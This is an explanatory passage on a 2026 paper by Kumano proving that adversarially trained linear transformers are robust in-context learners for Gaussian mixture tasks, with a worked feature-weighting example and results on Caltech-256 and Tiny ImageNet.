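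The strongest theoretical result is from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. It concerns in-context learning, where a network receives a few labelled examples along with each new input and adapts to the task without changing its weights. Kumano proves that, for a family of simple two-class tasks, a deep enough linear transformer that is adversarially trained on T tasks can resist attacks on new ones. Given N clean examples of a new task, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

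1/√T + 1/N

With ordinary pretraining, a gap generally remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, because ordinary and adversarial training weight features differently. Suppose the features vary independently, and feature i has variance λᵢ and differs between the classes in proportion to μᵢ. The best classifier gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without attacks and grows with the attack budget.

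If one feature is strong but noisy (μ = 1, λ = 1) and another is weak but consistent (μ = 0.1, λ = 0.01), their weights without attacks are 1 and 10, so each adds 1 to the average score of 2. But the weak feature is much easier to attack, because shifting it by only 0.2 changes the score by 2, which cancels the average. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. Nearly all of the average score of 0.51 then comes from the strong feature, and the same shift changes the score by only 0.02. A transformer pretrained without attacks learns the first set of weights, and nothing in the clean examples of a new task would cause it to weight features differently.

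The proof assumes that all tasks share the same means and variances apart from a rotation, which is not true of real image tasks. Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real images and tested them on pairs of classes that they had not seen in pretraining. Adversarial pretraining made the models more robust on these classes but less accurate on clean images. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.
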